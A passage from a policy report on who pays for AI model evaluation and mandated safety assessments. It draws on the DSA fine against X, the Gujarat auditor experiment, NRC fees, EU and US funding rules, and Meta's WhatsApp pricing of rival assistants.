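Paying the list price avoids the problem, at least for models on sale. An evaluator who buys access like any other customer owes the developer nothing. The developer may not know that a test is under way, in which case it can't give the evaluator a specially prepared version of the model. This advantage over free access is one reason to give evaluators money as well as accounts. A government or a charitable fund could buy tokens from several developers and distribute them without letting the developers choose who received them. But only the developer can grant access to unreleased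 models.

For those, someone other than the developer could at least decide who is qualified. The European think tank interface recommended that the AI Office accredit evaluators, with standards for competence and independence. Developers would then find it harder to reject an accredited critic as unqualified. Accreditation has its own cost, and a scheme designed around large testing companies could exclude the small academic groups that find unexpected problems.

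### What X charged researchers

Social media researchers have already had this dispute. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly accessible data to study risks such as election interference. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under that law, €40 million of it for failing to give researchers the required access.

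Twitter gave academics free access until the spring of 2023, after which they had to buy the same plans as businesses. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes a plan at about $100 a month that supplied 10,000 posts, far too few for most studies of a platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day. The next plan cost $5,000 a month, and the largest started at $42,000. A researcher's survey found that more than a hundred projects had stopped between April and November 2023.

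Price was therefore a barrier, but it explains only part of the fine. The duty began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. On 9 November, X introduced an application form that gave approved researchers the $5,000 plan free, so the Commission's finding on prices covers about ten weeks. The Commission found that the breach as a whole had lasted at least 27 months. It set one fine for all the failures in researchers' access and didn't say how much was due to the prices.

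Very few researchers got the free plan. X approved none of the 143 applications it received in 2023 until late January 2024. By May it had approved only 4.7% of those it had decided. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) also highlights this figure. Three employees reviewed applications alongside their other work. X rejected researchers for being outside the EU, which the law doesn't allow as a reason, and it interpreted the permitted research topics too narrowly. The researchers it accepted got too little data.

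X argued that researchers often pay for data and that grants exist for this. The European Commission replied that the law requires free access because it uses the words "shall give". It also noted that the grant X mentioned would have covered only a month and a half of the $5,000 plan. It added that even if the law allowed a fee, the fee could only cover the cost of providing the data and couldn't be part of the platform's commercial strategy.

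A court may make the final decision. According to a notice on EUR-Lex, one legal challenge includes the argument that the Commission was wrong to hold the applicant liable as a provider of X.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to correct the failures. *Commission accepts X's action plan* (European Commission) says that X will provide the data free, speed up its reviews and submit to an outside audit. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate". The Commission accepted it only after clarifying how X must carry it out.

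Bekavac and Palmieri also examined the research access that Meta and TikTok provide. They used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed during two elections, then looked for the same posts through the official research tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because it covered only accounts with enough followers. Collecting the comments on a handful of popular posts would use up its limit of 1,000 queries a week. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the website sends to a user's browser. A platform could therefore give every researcher free access and still supply data that misses the main problems.

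AI developers could make the same mistake by offering free access to a model while withholding its reasoning or the version without safeguards. The rule on price is harder to apply to them. X only had to send copies of posts it already had, whereas a developer has to run its model for every test, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars. That cost is a reason to limit how much use is free. The Commission's second argument is easier to apply, because under it a developer could charge for use above the limit, but only at cost.

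### Setting up an access programme

The developer should first publish eligibility criteria based on competence, security and a clear purpose. The EU code's examples of competence include three years of relevant work, a relevant doctorate or having designed a widely used test. The name or location of an applicant's employer shouldn't matter unless it creates a security or legal problem. The people who review applications should know the field and have no role in sales or public relations. They should reply within two weeks and give reasons, and a rejected applicant should be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

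The evaluator should base its token budget on the test, multiplying the number of tasks by the tokens per task and the number of repeats, then adding a margin for mistakes. For 78 tasks at 50 million tokens each, repeated eight times, this gives 31.2 billion tokens, or 39 billion with a 25% margin. A pilot on ten tasks can show whether 50 million tokens per task is enough. If the model is still solving more tasks as it approaches that limit, the evaluator should ask for a higher one or report that the result understates the model's ability. If results level off at five million, the developer can reduce the grant by 90%.

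The grant should be in tokens on a named model rather than in dollars, like a voucher in GPU-hours. It should also guarantee access to the model's next version on the same terms. Otherwise, the evaluator may have to stop halfway through a comparison when the developer replaces the model.

The rate limit depends on the token budget and the time available. Using 39 billion tokens in 28 days takes an average of just under a million tokens a minute. A limit of two million would leave half the time free for setting up and repairing failed runs. If the developer allows only five days, the limit has to rise to about 11 million to leave the same margin. A developer that can't supply that capacity should allow more time. Each evaluator should have a separate account. The developer should also publish its standard limits, as the Commission expects X to do, so that applicants can ask for higher limits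 at the start.

The rules for renewing an evaluator's access shouldn't depend on what the evaluator found. A grant of access could last two years and renew automatically unless the evaluator has broken a published condition, such as a ban on leaking confidential information. A developer that wants to end a grant for any other reason could give six months' notice and let current tests finish. An outside panel should decide disputes. The developer should publish how many evaluators it accepted, rejected and declined to renew, so that outsiders could see a pattern of dropping critics.

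Evaluators also need a way to avoid paying for tests that others have already run. The Hugging Face article describes how a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model because the others published only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition has a common format for detailed results, called Every Eval Ever, and software that converts records from popular testing tools, including AISI's Inspect, to that format. If four teams shared the results of one $7,020 pass instead of each running their own, they would save $21,060, enough for three more passes on new questions.

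Free access could require evaluators to deposit their results within, say, three months, along with the token budget, scaffold and cost. They should keep some tasks private, since developers might train on published ones, and restrict access to records that explain how to carry out an attack. A second team should still rerun a random tenth of the tasks, because an error in a shared result would spread to everyone who relied on it. At these prices, the rerun would cost about $700.

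## Setting fees for required assessments

Developers can choose whether to give evaluators free access, but when a law requires an assessment, lawmakers have to decide who pays the assessor. Developers can't skip the assessment, but they can decide whether to ask for advice beforehand, volunteer information about a problem or request a second test. How they pay can discourage all three.

### Four ways to raise the money

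An assessor can charge a set fee for each assessment or bill by the hour. Lawmakers can instead fund assessments through an annual levy based on each developer's size, or through general taxation.

| Basis | Early advice | Reporting a problem | A second test | Effect on the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per assessment | Free only if the fee includes it | Costs a full fee if it leads to a new assessment | Costs a full fee, even if little has changed | Earns more by working quickly |
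| Hourly rate | Every technical question costs money | Costs more the longer the investigation takes | Costs less than the first if little has changed | Earns more by working slowly |
| Annual levy by size | No extra charge | No extra charge | No extra charge | Has a secure income and little reason to cut costs |
| General taxation | No extra charge | No extra charge | No extra charge | Depends on yearly budgets and may have long queues |

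A levy and general taxation have the same effect on a developer deciding whether to ask for a second test. They differ in who pays for the system and how easily it can run short of money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate the most advanced models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute points out that the strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's capacity. If taxes funded the evaluations, Congress could weaken the rule by cutting the budget, without amending the law.

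Removing the charge won't always persuade a developer to report a problem, since the developer may worry far more about fines or bad publicity. But it makes little sense to give developers another reason to keep quiet by billing them for the investigation.

### A $200,000 fee for two developers

Suppose a law requires a yearly assessment of two developers, and each assessment costs the regulator $200,000. The small developer has annual revenue of $10 million and the large one $1.99 billion. The regulator could charge each a flat $200,000, or raise the same $400,000 through a levy of 0.02% of revenue.

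During the year, each developer fixes a weakness and considers a voluntary repeat test. The test would cost the regulator $60,000, because it covers only what has changed. The developer would pay another $200,000 under the flat fee, whereas under the levy the regulator would add the $60,000 to the next year's total.

| Charge | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment, flat fee | $200,000 (2% of revenue) | $200,000 (0.01% of revenue) |
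| First assessment, levy | $2,000 (0.02% of revenue) | $398,000 (0.02% of revenue) |
| One repeat test, flat fee | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| One repeat test, levy | $300 the next year | $59,700 the next year |

Suppose the repeat test is worth $50,000 to the small developer and $250,000 to the large one. Either developer's test is also worth $500,000 to other people. The large developer asks for the test under both the levy and the flat fee. The small developer asks for it only under the levy, so the flat fee prevents a test that costs $60,000 and brings $550,000 of benefit. An hourly rate would cut the price to $60,000, but that is still more than the test is worth to the small developer.

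Under the levy, repeat tests would be free to request, so they would need a limit, perhaps one for each documented fix. The large developer would also have a reason to lobby for fewer tests, because it pays 99.5% of the cost of every repeat, including those its rival requests.

A regulator could keep the flat fee but have it cover one repeat test. The fee would then be $260,000, or 2.6% of the small developer's revenue. The developer would not have to pay extra for a second test, but the first would be harder to afford.

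### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Whether developers pay the assessor directly matters, as well as how much they pay. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors check whether industrial plants comply with pollution limits. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the next year's work.

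Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested an alternative over two years. Their sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
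- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

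Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives, not their skill.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between plants) compared with plants under the old system. That effect is modest, but the plants with the highest emissions made most of the reductions.

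Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A government that adopted only the central pool might get much less benefit. The experiment also didn't compare ways of raising money for the pool, so it gives no reason to prefer a levy to taxes.

### What would carry over to AI auditors

The same conflict of interest would arise in AI audits. A developer that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one, even if the law forbids it from tying payment to the result. The auditor knows this, and so has a reason to be lenient from the first report.

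A fixed fee has a weakness too, because an auditor who does less work keeps more of the money. Repeat checks can prevent this if the auditor has enough to lose. Suppose cutting corners saves the auditor an amount s, a repeat check takes place with probability q and always exposes the shortcut, and exposure costs the auditor L. Honest work pays when

qL > s

If 20% of audits are checked, the amount an auditor loses when caught taking a shortcut (L) must be more than five times the amount the shortcut saves (s) to deter it. An auditor who could save $50,000 by running fewer tests must stand to lose more than $250,000, for instance in future assignments. If each check had only a 50% chance of detecting a shortcut, that threshold would double to $500,000.

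AI results are harder to check than chimney readings. A second technician can remeasure a chimney with a standard instrument and compare the reading with a numerical limit, but two competent AI auditors may get different results because they gave the model different token budgets or tools. A fair repeat check would require the first auditor to record those settings and the developer to keep the tested version of the model available. Even then, rerunning a cyberattack test is much easier than checking a judgement that a company's safety policies are "adequate".

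Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading AI developers, so an assessor that lost one as a client could lose a fifth of the market. Few assessors are qualified, and some may already have done paid work for the developer. A regulator could approve a pool of assessors in advance, check their security and conflicts of interest, and then draw at random from those that pass. With only two eligible firms, the draw would add little independence, though it would still take the choice away from the developer.

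The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce in AI. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that exceeded the limits, even by closing them, so plants had reason to fear an honest report. If an AI regulator can only publish the report, better auditing may inform the public more accurately without making the models much safer.

### Nuclear safety by the hour

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a large-scale example of hourly billing. By law, it must recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. According to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), it needed to raise about $819 million that year. It expected only $188 million from service fees, such as hourly charges for reviews and inspections, and the other $631 million from annual fees, including $5.55 million for each operating power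 reactor.

The standard rate is $337 an hour, up from $318. Direct staff pay accounts for about $154 of this, programme support for $49 and agency overheads, such as offices and computer systems, for $133. The rate rose even though the costs it covers fell by 3.3%, because staff departures helped cut the number of billable hours by 8.7%. A new AI regulator with few assessors and a large fixed overhead could likewise charge its highest hourly rate when it has the least capacity.

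Applicants with advanced reactor designs pay a lower rate of $154 an hour. Congress created the rate in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025 at $148. The rate leaves out overheads and support costs, which taxpayers cover, so other nuclear companies don't pay for the discount. A 2,000-hour review costs $308,000 at the lower rate and $674,000 at the standard one. A government could use the same method for small AI developers, charging them for the assessor's time and paying the overheads itself.

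The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't bill for introductory, high-level meetings, but it must charge once technical discussions start. One hundred hours of technical advice before an application cost $33,700, or $15,400 at the lower rate. Advice is probably most useful at this stage, because the applicant can still change the design cheaply. The NRC expects early discussions to lead to better applications and quicker reviews, so the applicant may recover some of the cost later.

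Hourly inspection fees can also discourage companies from volunteering concerns. If a company raises a concern and the NRC spends 200 hours inspecting it, the company is billed $67,400. The company may be legally required to report serious problems, but it has more discretion over minor doubts.

Since 1 October 2026, the NRC has capped the service fee for each application it accepts for a formal safety review. It sets a maximum for each type of application and a lower cap where the particular case allows. If a review costs more than the cap, neither the applicant nor other companies pay the difference. The cap can rise only for "applicant failure", which means that something a diligent applicant could control, and that the NRC did not cause, substantially delays the review or significantly increases the work.

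Commenters on the draft rule worried that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants would have a reason to respond slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed and said the caps would encourage staff to identify important safety issues early. The caps are too new to show who was right.

An AI regulator copying this system would need to change how it treats pauses. The NRC gives an applicant's request to pause a review as an example of applicant failure. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability halfway through an assessment should be able to pause the assessment and fix the problem without risking a higher bill.

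The NRC also sets flat fees for certain routine licences by multiplying the average number of staff hours by the hourly rate, and every two years it reviews the hours that staff actually spent. An AI regulator could adapt this method by billing its first few assessments by the hour, then using the records to set a flat fee. It could calculate a separate average for repeat tests to avoid charging the full fee for a small piece of work.

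### The EU's fee on large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission charges very large platforms and search engines an annual levy to cover the cost of supervising them. Each company's share depends mainly on its average number of monthly users, but can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. Asking the Commission a question or reporting a problem doesn't increase a company's levy.

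Under the cap, a company with no profit pays nothing, and the others make up the shortfall. Suppose supervision costs €20 million. Platform A has 300 million users and makes a loss, while platform B has 100 million users and a profit of €40 billion. If fees depended only on user numbers, A would pay €15 million and B €5 million. With the cap, A pays nothing and B pays the full €20 million. Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reported that Meta and TikTok objected to this effect.

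The two companies challenged their 2023 fees in court and won on a narrower point. On 10 September 2025, the EU General Court annulled the decisions that had set the fees, in *TikTok Technology v Commission* and a parallel judgment for Meta. The Commission had put its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. As eucrim, a European law journal, explains, the DSA required it to use a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and EU governments can block.

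The companies didn't get their money back straight away. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. The court found no error in the obligation to pay. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024. Because the fee can't exceed 0.05% of profit, a fee of that size implies a profit of at least €22 billion, so it is unlikely to affect how Meta runs its services.

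For AI, a cap based on profit would be a poor choice because a developer can lose money for years while building the models that most need assessment. Revenue is harder to reduce to zero, but a fee based on it would still miss a developer that used a powerful model only internally. A levy could combine revenue with spending on computing. Whatever the formula, the law should specify who may set the counting method, and by what procedure, before the first invoices are sent.

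### Fees under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives small companies cheaper assessments and free early help. Article 62, as adopted in 2024, requires those setting assessment fees to consider the needs of small and medium-sized providers and to reduce the fees in proportion to providers' size, market size and other relevant indicators, but it sets no percentage. Providers pay these fees when an outside assessor, called a notified body, checks a high-risk system. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, providers check their own systems and pay no such fee.

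The discount could make notified bodies reluctant to take on small customers. These bodies are often private companies, and Article 62 provides no money to replace the lost income, so they would have to charge larger customers more or accept a lower profit. The NRC's discount avoids this problem because taxpayers fund it.

Article 58 of the 2024 text of the EU AI Act gives small and medium-sized companies free access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop or test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before putting them on the market. Authorities may still recover exceptional costs if they do so fairly and proportionately. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines under the Act, though they remain liable for harm to others. Smaller companies can therefore usually tell the regulator about a problem early without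 being charged for advice or fined.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, shows that Article 1 now includes small mid-caps, companies somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized, in its description of who the Act's support measures focus on. Article 1 only summarises what the Act covers, so it doesn't by itself entitle these companies to a discount. A small mid-cap planning its budget should check the amended Articles 58 and 62 and ask the notified body for a quote.

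### Funding clauses in US bills

Congress hasn't passed a law requiring such assessments, but the main House bill would have developers pay private assessors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, sets different duties by size:

- A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. This applies to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years.
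- A very large developer must also hire a government-licensed assessor, which judges whether its safety measures are adequate and reports at least every six months. The thresholds are revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period.

Developers need a licensed assessor only if they meet both the revenue and the spending threshold. A developer that had spent $20 billion but earned only $3 billion would need the annual audit but not the licensed assessor, even if its models were among the most dangerous.

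The bill lets a large developer pay its auditor if neither has a financial interest in the other and the payment doesn't depend on the results. Anthropic has proposed a similar ban on payment by result in its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Neither ban would have solved the problem in Gujarat if auditors still depended on the plants for next year's work.

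Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could revoke an assessor's licence for losing its independence or, in most cases, for approving a model that turned out to be inadequately protected. Congress would receive a yearly report on whether assessors were independent of the AI industry. But the bill would shield licensed assessors from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so they would have less to lose from careless work. The bill doesn't require random assignment or a central pool.

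The government could order a further assessment of a very large developer, for example to confirm earlier findings or after a serious safety incident. The clause doesn't specify who pays. If the developer does, reporting an incident could lead to a large expense, though failing to report would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The only fee for large developers in the bill's reporting rules covers the cost of running a public register, not assessments.

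An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have provided more public funding. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, in addition to fees from assessors and large developers. If half of the $100 million went on assessing five developers, each developer's assessment would have $10 million a year. Representative Pramila Jayapal has instead proposed requiring AI companies to hold a charter and using charter fees to fund a new regulator. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes this as a framework rather than an introduced bill.

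The funding clauses in the FRONTIER Act may still change. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that the new text hadn't appeared. The sponsors could keep private assessors and still apply the lesson from Gujarat if the government chose the assessor and paid it from a levy on developers. The levy could also cover a set number of hours of early advice and one repeat test after each documented fix. Random reruns would need their own budget, because an assessor who had to pay for them would have a reason to run fewer and make them easier.

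## Checking that customers are charged on equal terms

A fee set by law usually follows one formula for every developer, but two commercial customers may pay different amounts for the same model without being able to see each other's contracts. ICAO's principle of non-discrimination deals mainly with unequal treatment of foreign and domestic airlines. AI providers are more likely to favour customers that buy a lot, that they partly own or that don't compete with them.

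### Three questions about a price difference

1. Are the customers making comparable use of the service? This depends on what the provider has to do for them, not on who they are. A bank and an evaluator who send the same volume of requests to the same model make comparable use of it. A customer who needs an answer within a second and one who can wait overnight don't.

2. Do their terms differ? Prices are the easiest terms to compare, but one customer may also have a lower rate limit, shorter notice of changes or later access to new models. It helps to work out what the same job would cost, and how long it would take, under each contract.

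3. Does cost or a stated public purpose justify the difference? If the reason is cost, the gap in price should be about as large as the gap in cost. If the reason is a public purpose, the provider should state it in advance and offer the same terms to everyone who serves it. A reason that first appears after a complaint deserves less weight.

Unlike regulators, customers usually can't demand to see other customers' contracts. A large buyer can ask for a clause promising that no comparable customer pays less. Providers bound by such clauses will offer fewer discounts, because they have to extend each one to all their customers. A clause that covers only logs, monitoring and evaluator access would deter fewer discounts.

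### Volume discounts

Large customers often cost less to serve per token. If a provider spends $500 a year on billing and support for each account, whatever its size, that adds 50 cents per million tokens for a customer who uses a billion tokens a year, and half a cent for one who uses 100 billion. On a price of $8 per million tokens, the difference justifies a discount of about 6%.

If the larger customer gets 20% off, the provider needs another reason for most of the discount. Steady demand could be one, since it lets the provider reserve chips at a lower rate. An evaluator who uses the model for two weeks a year doesn't offer that advantage, but one who commits to the same steady use should get the same price.

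Published discount tiers are easier to check than negotiated ones, and they let small customers combine their orders. For example, twenty research groups that use five billion tokens each could buy 100 billion through one account with one bill. If the provider refused them the large customer's discount, it couldn't justify the refusal by citing billing costs.

### Credits from an investor

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. All three investors also sell computing power to the developers they partly own. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that these partnerships required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud.

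Whether such a deal includes a discount depends on what the developer gives in return. For example, a cloud company might provide $500 million in credits, enough for 125 million GPU-hours at a list price of $4.00 an hour, and receive shares.

| Value of the shares | Price paid per GPU-hour | Possible justification |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $4.00 | None needed, because this is the list price |
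| $350 million | $2.80 | A long commitment, if other customers get the same rate for one |
| $200 million | $1.60 | Hard to find, unless the chips would otherwise stand idle |

A private company's shares are hard to value, and the investor may have helped set their price in the latest funding round. An auditor can avoid having to value the shares by checking what the developer pays for computing after the credits run out.

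During a chip shortage, priority access can matter more than price. If a cloud company gives new chips first to an AI developer it has invested in, an independent evaluator may not get any until after the model it wanted to test has been released. The cloud company could publish how it allocates scarce chips and honour evaluators' bookings in the order it received them.

### Rivals and restricted models

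Developers commonly forbid customers to use a model to build a competing one. Their reason is commercial, as they don't want rivals to train on the model's answers. They can't justify the ban by cost, because a rival's requests may be identical to anyone else's. Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers unless it dominates the market.

Testing a competitor's model for dangerous behaviour doesn't copy it, so a ban should allow it. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms, but told Wired that OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A broad definition of "competitor" could also include a smaller firm that trains a cheap monitor on a large model's judgements.

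Restricted models differ because the provider has to vet the customers. OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6 Cyber as for GPT-6 Astra, so the coding session in the earlier example would cost $2.50 instead of $1.25. If vetting a customer cost $2,000, the surcharge would recover that after 1,600 sessions, and the customer would keep paying it afterward. The model may also cost more to run, but if the surcharge is meant to cover vetting, a single fee would match the expense better than a surcharge on every token, which charges the most to the security teams that do the most work.

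### Is a lower price for safety work discrimination?

Two companies may send identical traffic to the same model, one to monitor its agents and the other to sort customer emails. A discount for monitoring then gives one of two comparable customers better terms. Since both cost the same to serve, the discount has to be justified by a public purpose.

Under paragraph 2.2(e) of ICAO's Doc 9082, airports may modify their charges for specific purposes. Its examples include peak pricing and discounts for "a particular aircraft operator" to attract new services. The purpose and criteria for any change must be consistent with all four charging principles. A discount for one airline is hard to reconcile with uniform conditions for all, unless any other airline offering a similar new service could also get it.

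By that reading, a discount for safety work is acceptable if customers qualify by doing the work. A provider could offer it to anyone who runs a monitor on their own agents' logs, including competitors and critics. A discount limited to chosen "safety partners" would not be acceptable, nor would one limited to evaluators who let the provider approve their reports.

Someone has to pay for a discount on monitoring. If monitoring brings in 2% of a provider's revenue and the provider cuts the price of monitoring by a fifth, raising all other prices by about 0.4% would make up the loss. The provider should publish that amount, as with other safety costs it includes in its general price.

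Under ICAO's rules, an airport with a noise problem may add surcharges or rebates to its landing fee, but it may not recover more than it spends dealing with the noise. The charges must also not be "prohibitively high" for certain aircraft. An AI provider could similarly charge more to customers who run agents without a monitor, if unmonitored agents cost it more in investigations. It would have to keep the surcharge low enough that those customers could still afford the service.

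### How Meta priced rival assistants on WhatsApp

A dispute over WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, shows how a price can keep customers out altogether. The case concerns competition between AI assistants, not safety, and the European Commission has so far reached only provisional findings.

Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT and other assistants on WhatsApp through the interface that businesses use to message their customers. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose assistants. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, leaving Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. Businesses could still use AI for customer support (Pinsent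 Masons, 2025).

The European Commission opened an investigation in December and warned Meta in February that it might step in before the investigation ended. On 4 March, Meta offered to readmit its rivals for a fee. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe*, citing TechCrunch, put the fee at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. The fee applied to ordinary replies to users. Other businesses paid nothing for such replies at the time, according to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*.

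At those rates, a user who received 100 replies a month would cost an assistant's developer between €4.90 and €13.23. Generating a reply with GPT-6.2 Sol costs half a US cent if the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300, so delivering it would have cost about ten times as much, even in the country with the lowest rate. Reuters' *Meta to allow AI bot rivals on WhatsApp* reported that the head of the company behind Poke, an assistant that competes with Meta AI, called the rates "vexatious pricing".

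On 15 April, the Commission sent Meta its preliminary view that the fee seemed to exclude rivals as the ban had, according to PPC Land. Meta then proposed free access up to a usage limit and a fee beyond it, according to The Next Web's *Meta offers rival AI chatbots a limited free pass into WhatsApp*. Meta stopped charging the fee on 13 May, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

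On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. It described the fee as "in practice equivalent to the previous access ban" (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first (Ribera, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

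Meta replied that the Commission was letting OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta appealed to the EU General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May, and the appeal is pending. The court can suspend such an order while it considers an appeal, as it did with a 2001 order discussed in Houthoff's *A rare show of force*. In mid-October, Meta's price page still listed the service as free for AI assistants in the EU.

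### When a price works as a refusal

The answers to the three questions count against Meta's fee. In March, Meta charged at least 4.9 cents for each reply from an assistant and nothing for replies that a customer-support bot sent through the same interface. If assistants send more messages, charging everyone the same rate would already make them pay more, so Meta's argument that chatbots strain its systems doesn't justify a separate fee. The Commission also rejected that argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

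Prices in Brazil allow a more direct comparison. Meta's fee for AI assistants there was 6.25 cents per message. Since 1 October, other businesses have paid the same rate for replies as for order updates. Meta (2026) gave that rate as 0.68 cents in July. If neither rate has changed, the provider of an AI assistant pays about nine times as much as a shop for the same delivery. To justify the difference, Meta would have to show that the assistant's messages cost it about nine times as much.

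Meta's complaint about free access has become stronger, however. In June, businesses in Europe paid for marketing messages but not for ordinary replies, so the order gave assistants the same terms for replies as everyone else. Meta began charging other businesses, including small shops, for replies on 1 October, but the order keeps replies free for assistants such as OpenAI's. Charging everyone the same rate would be fairer, but restoring the old terms meant the Commission didn't have to calculate a rate during its investigation.

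Developers that have promised to give evaluators access could use a price in the same way. A developer that charged $500,000 to test a version of its model without safeguards would technically keep its promise but exclude almost every independent evaluator. Anyone judging such a fee can compare it with the cost of providing access and with what other customers pay, and check how many evaluators have paid it.

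Competition law would probably not help those evaluators. The Commission's case depends on Meta having a dominant position in messaging, and the market for AI models is much more competitive. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* adds that an abuse is easier to establish when a company withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start, and an evaluator may never have had access. A rule or contract that requires access for evaluators therefore needs its own limit on the fee.

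### Margin squeeze

A supplier can also shut out competitors through a margin squeeze. It sells them an input and also sells a finished product made with that input. It charges so much for the input, or so little for the product, that an equally efficient competitor can't make a profit.

In a hypothetical example, a developer sells a monitoring service and also sells model access to an independent monitoring firm. Both charge customers $400 to monitor a billion tokens of logs. The firm pays $340 for model access at list prices, while running the model costs the developer $170.

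| Per billion tokens of logs | Developer's monitor | Independent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the customer | $400 | $400 |
| Model access | $170 | $340 |
| Software and staff | $100 | $100 |
| Profit or loss | $130 profit | $40 loss |

The independent firm is just as efficient, with the same $100 in monitoring costs. To check for a squeeze, an auditor calculates whether the developer's own monitoring business would lose money if it paid the $340 that outsiders pay for model access. Here it would, so the margin is too small. The developer could fix this by cutting the price of model access to $300 or raising the price of its monitor to $440.

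The squeeze works only if the independent firm needs that developer's model. If it can use a similar model from another company for $250, it makes a $50 profit. The danger is greater when only the developer can supply something essential, such as a model's full reasoning. The EU's highest court treats a margin squeeze by a dominant company as an abuse in its own right, but in 2009 the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim against a supplier that had no duty to deal with its rivals.

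Meta's prices in Brazil show how this can look in practice. Meta's AI agent for businesses costs about four to five cents per message, including delivery. A rival assistant pays 6.25 cents for delivery alone, so it couldn't match Meta's price even if its AI cost nothing to run. This is only an illustration, because the 6.25-cent fee applies to general-purpose assistants, which don't compete directly with a tool for answering a shop's customers. For customer-service tools, delivery adds only 0.68 cents, and Meta estimates the total at two to ten cents per message with another company's AI.

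Free safety measures can also make it hard for independent suppliers to compete. Anthropic doesn't charge for the automated scans in its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and a firm that sells the same monitoring can't compete with a price of zero. Customers get more monitoring but may have nobody independent to check it. A provider could give customers who choose an outside monitor a credit equal to what it would have spent on its own scan. That makes less sense where the provider needs to run its scan anyway to detect attacks across many customers.

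### The cost of leaving a cloud provider

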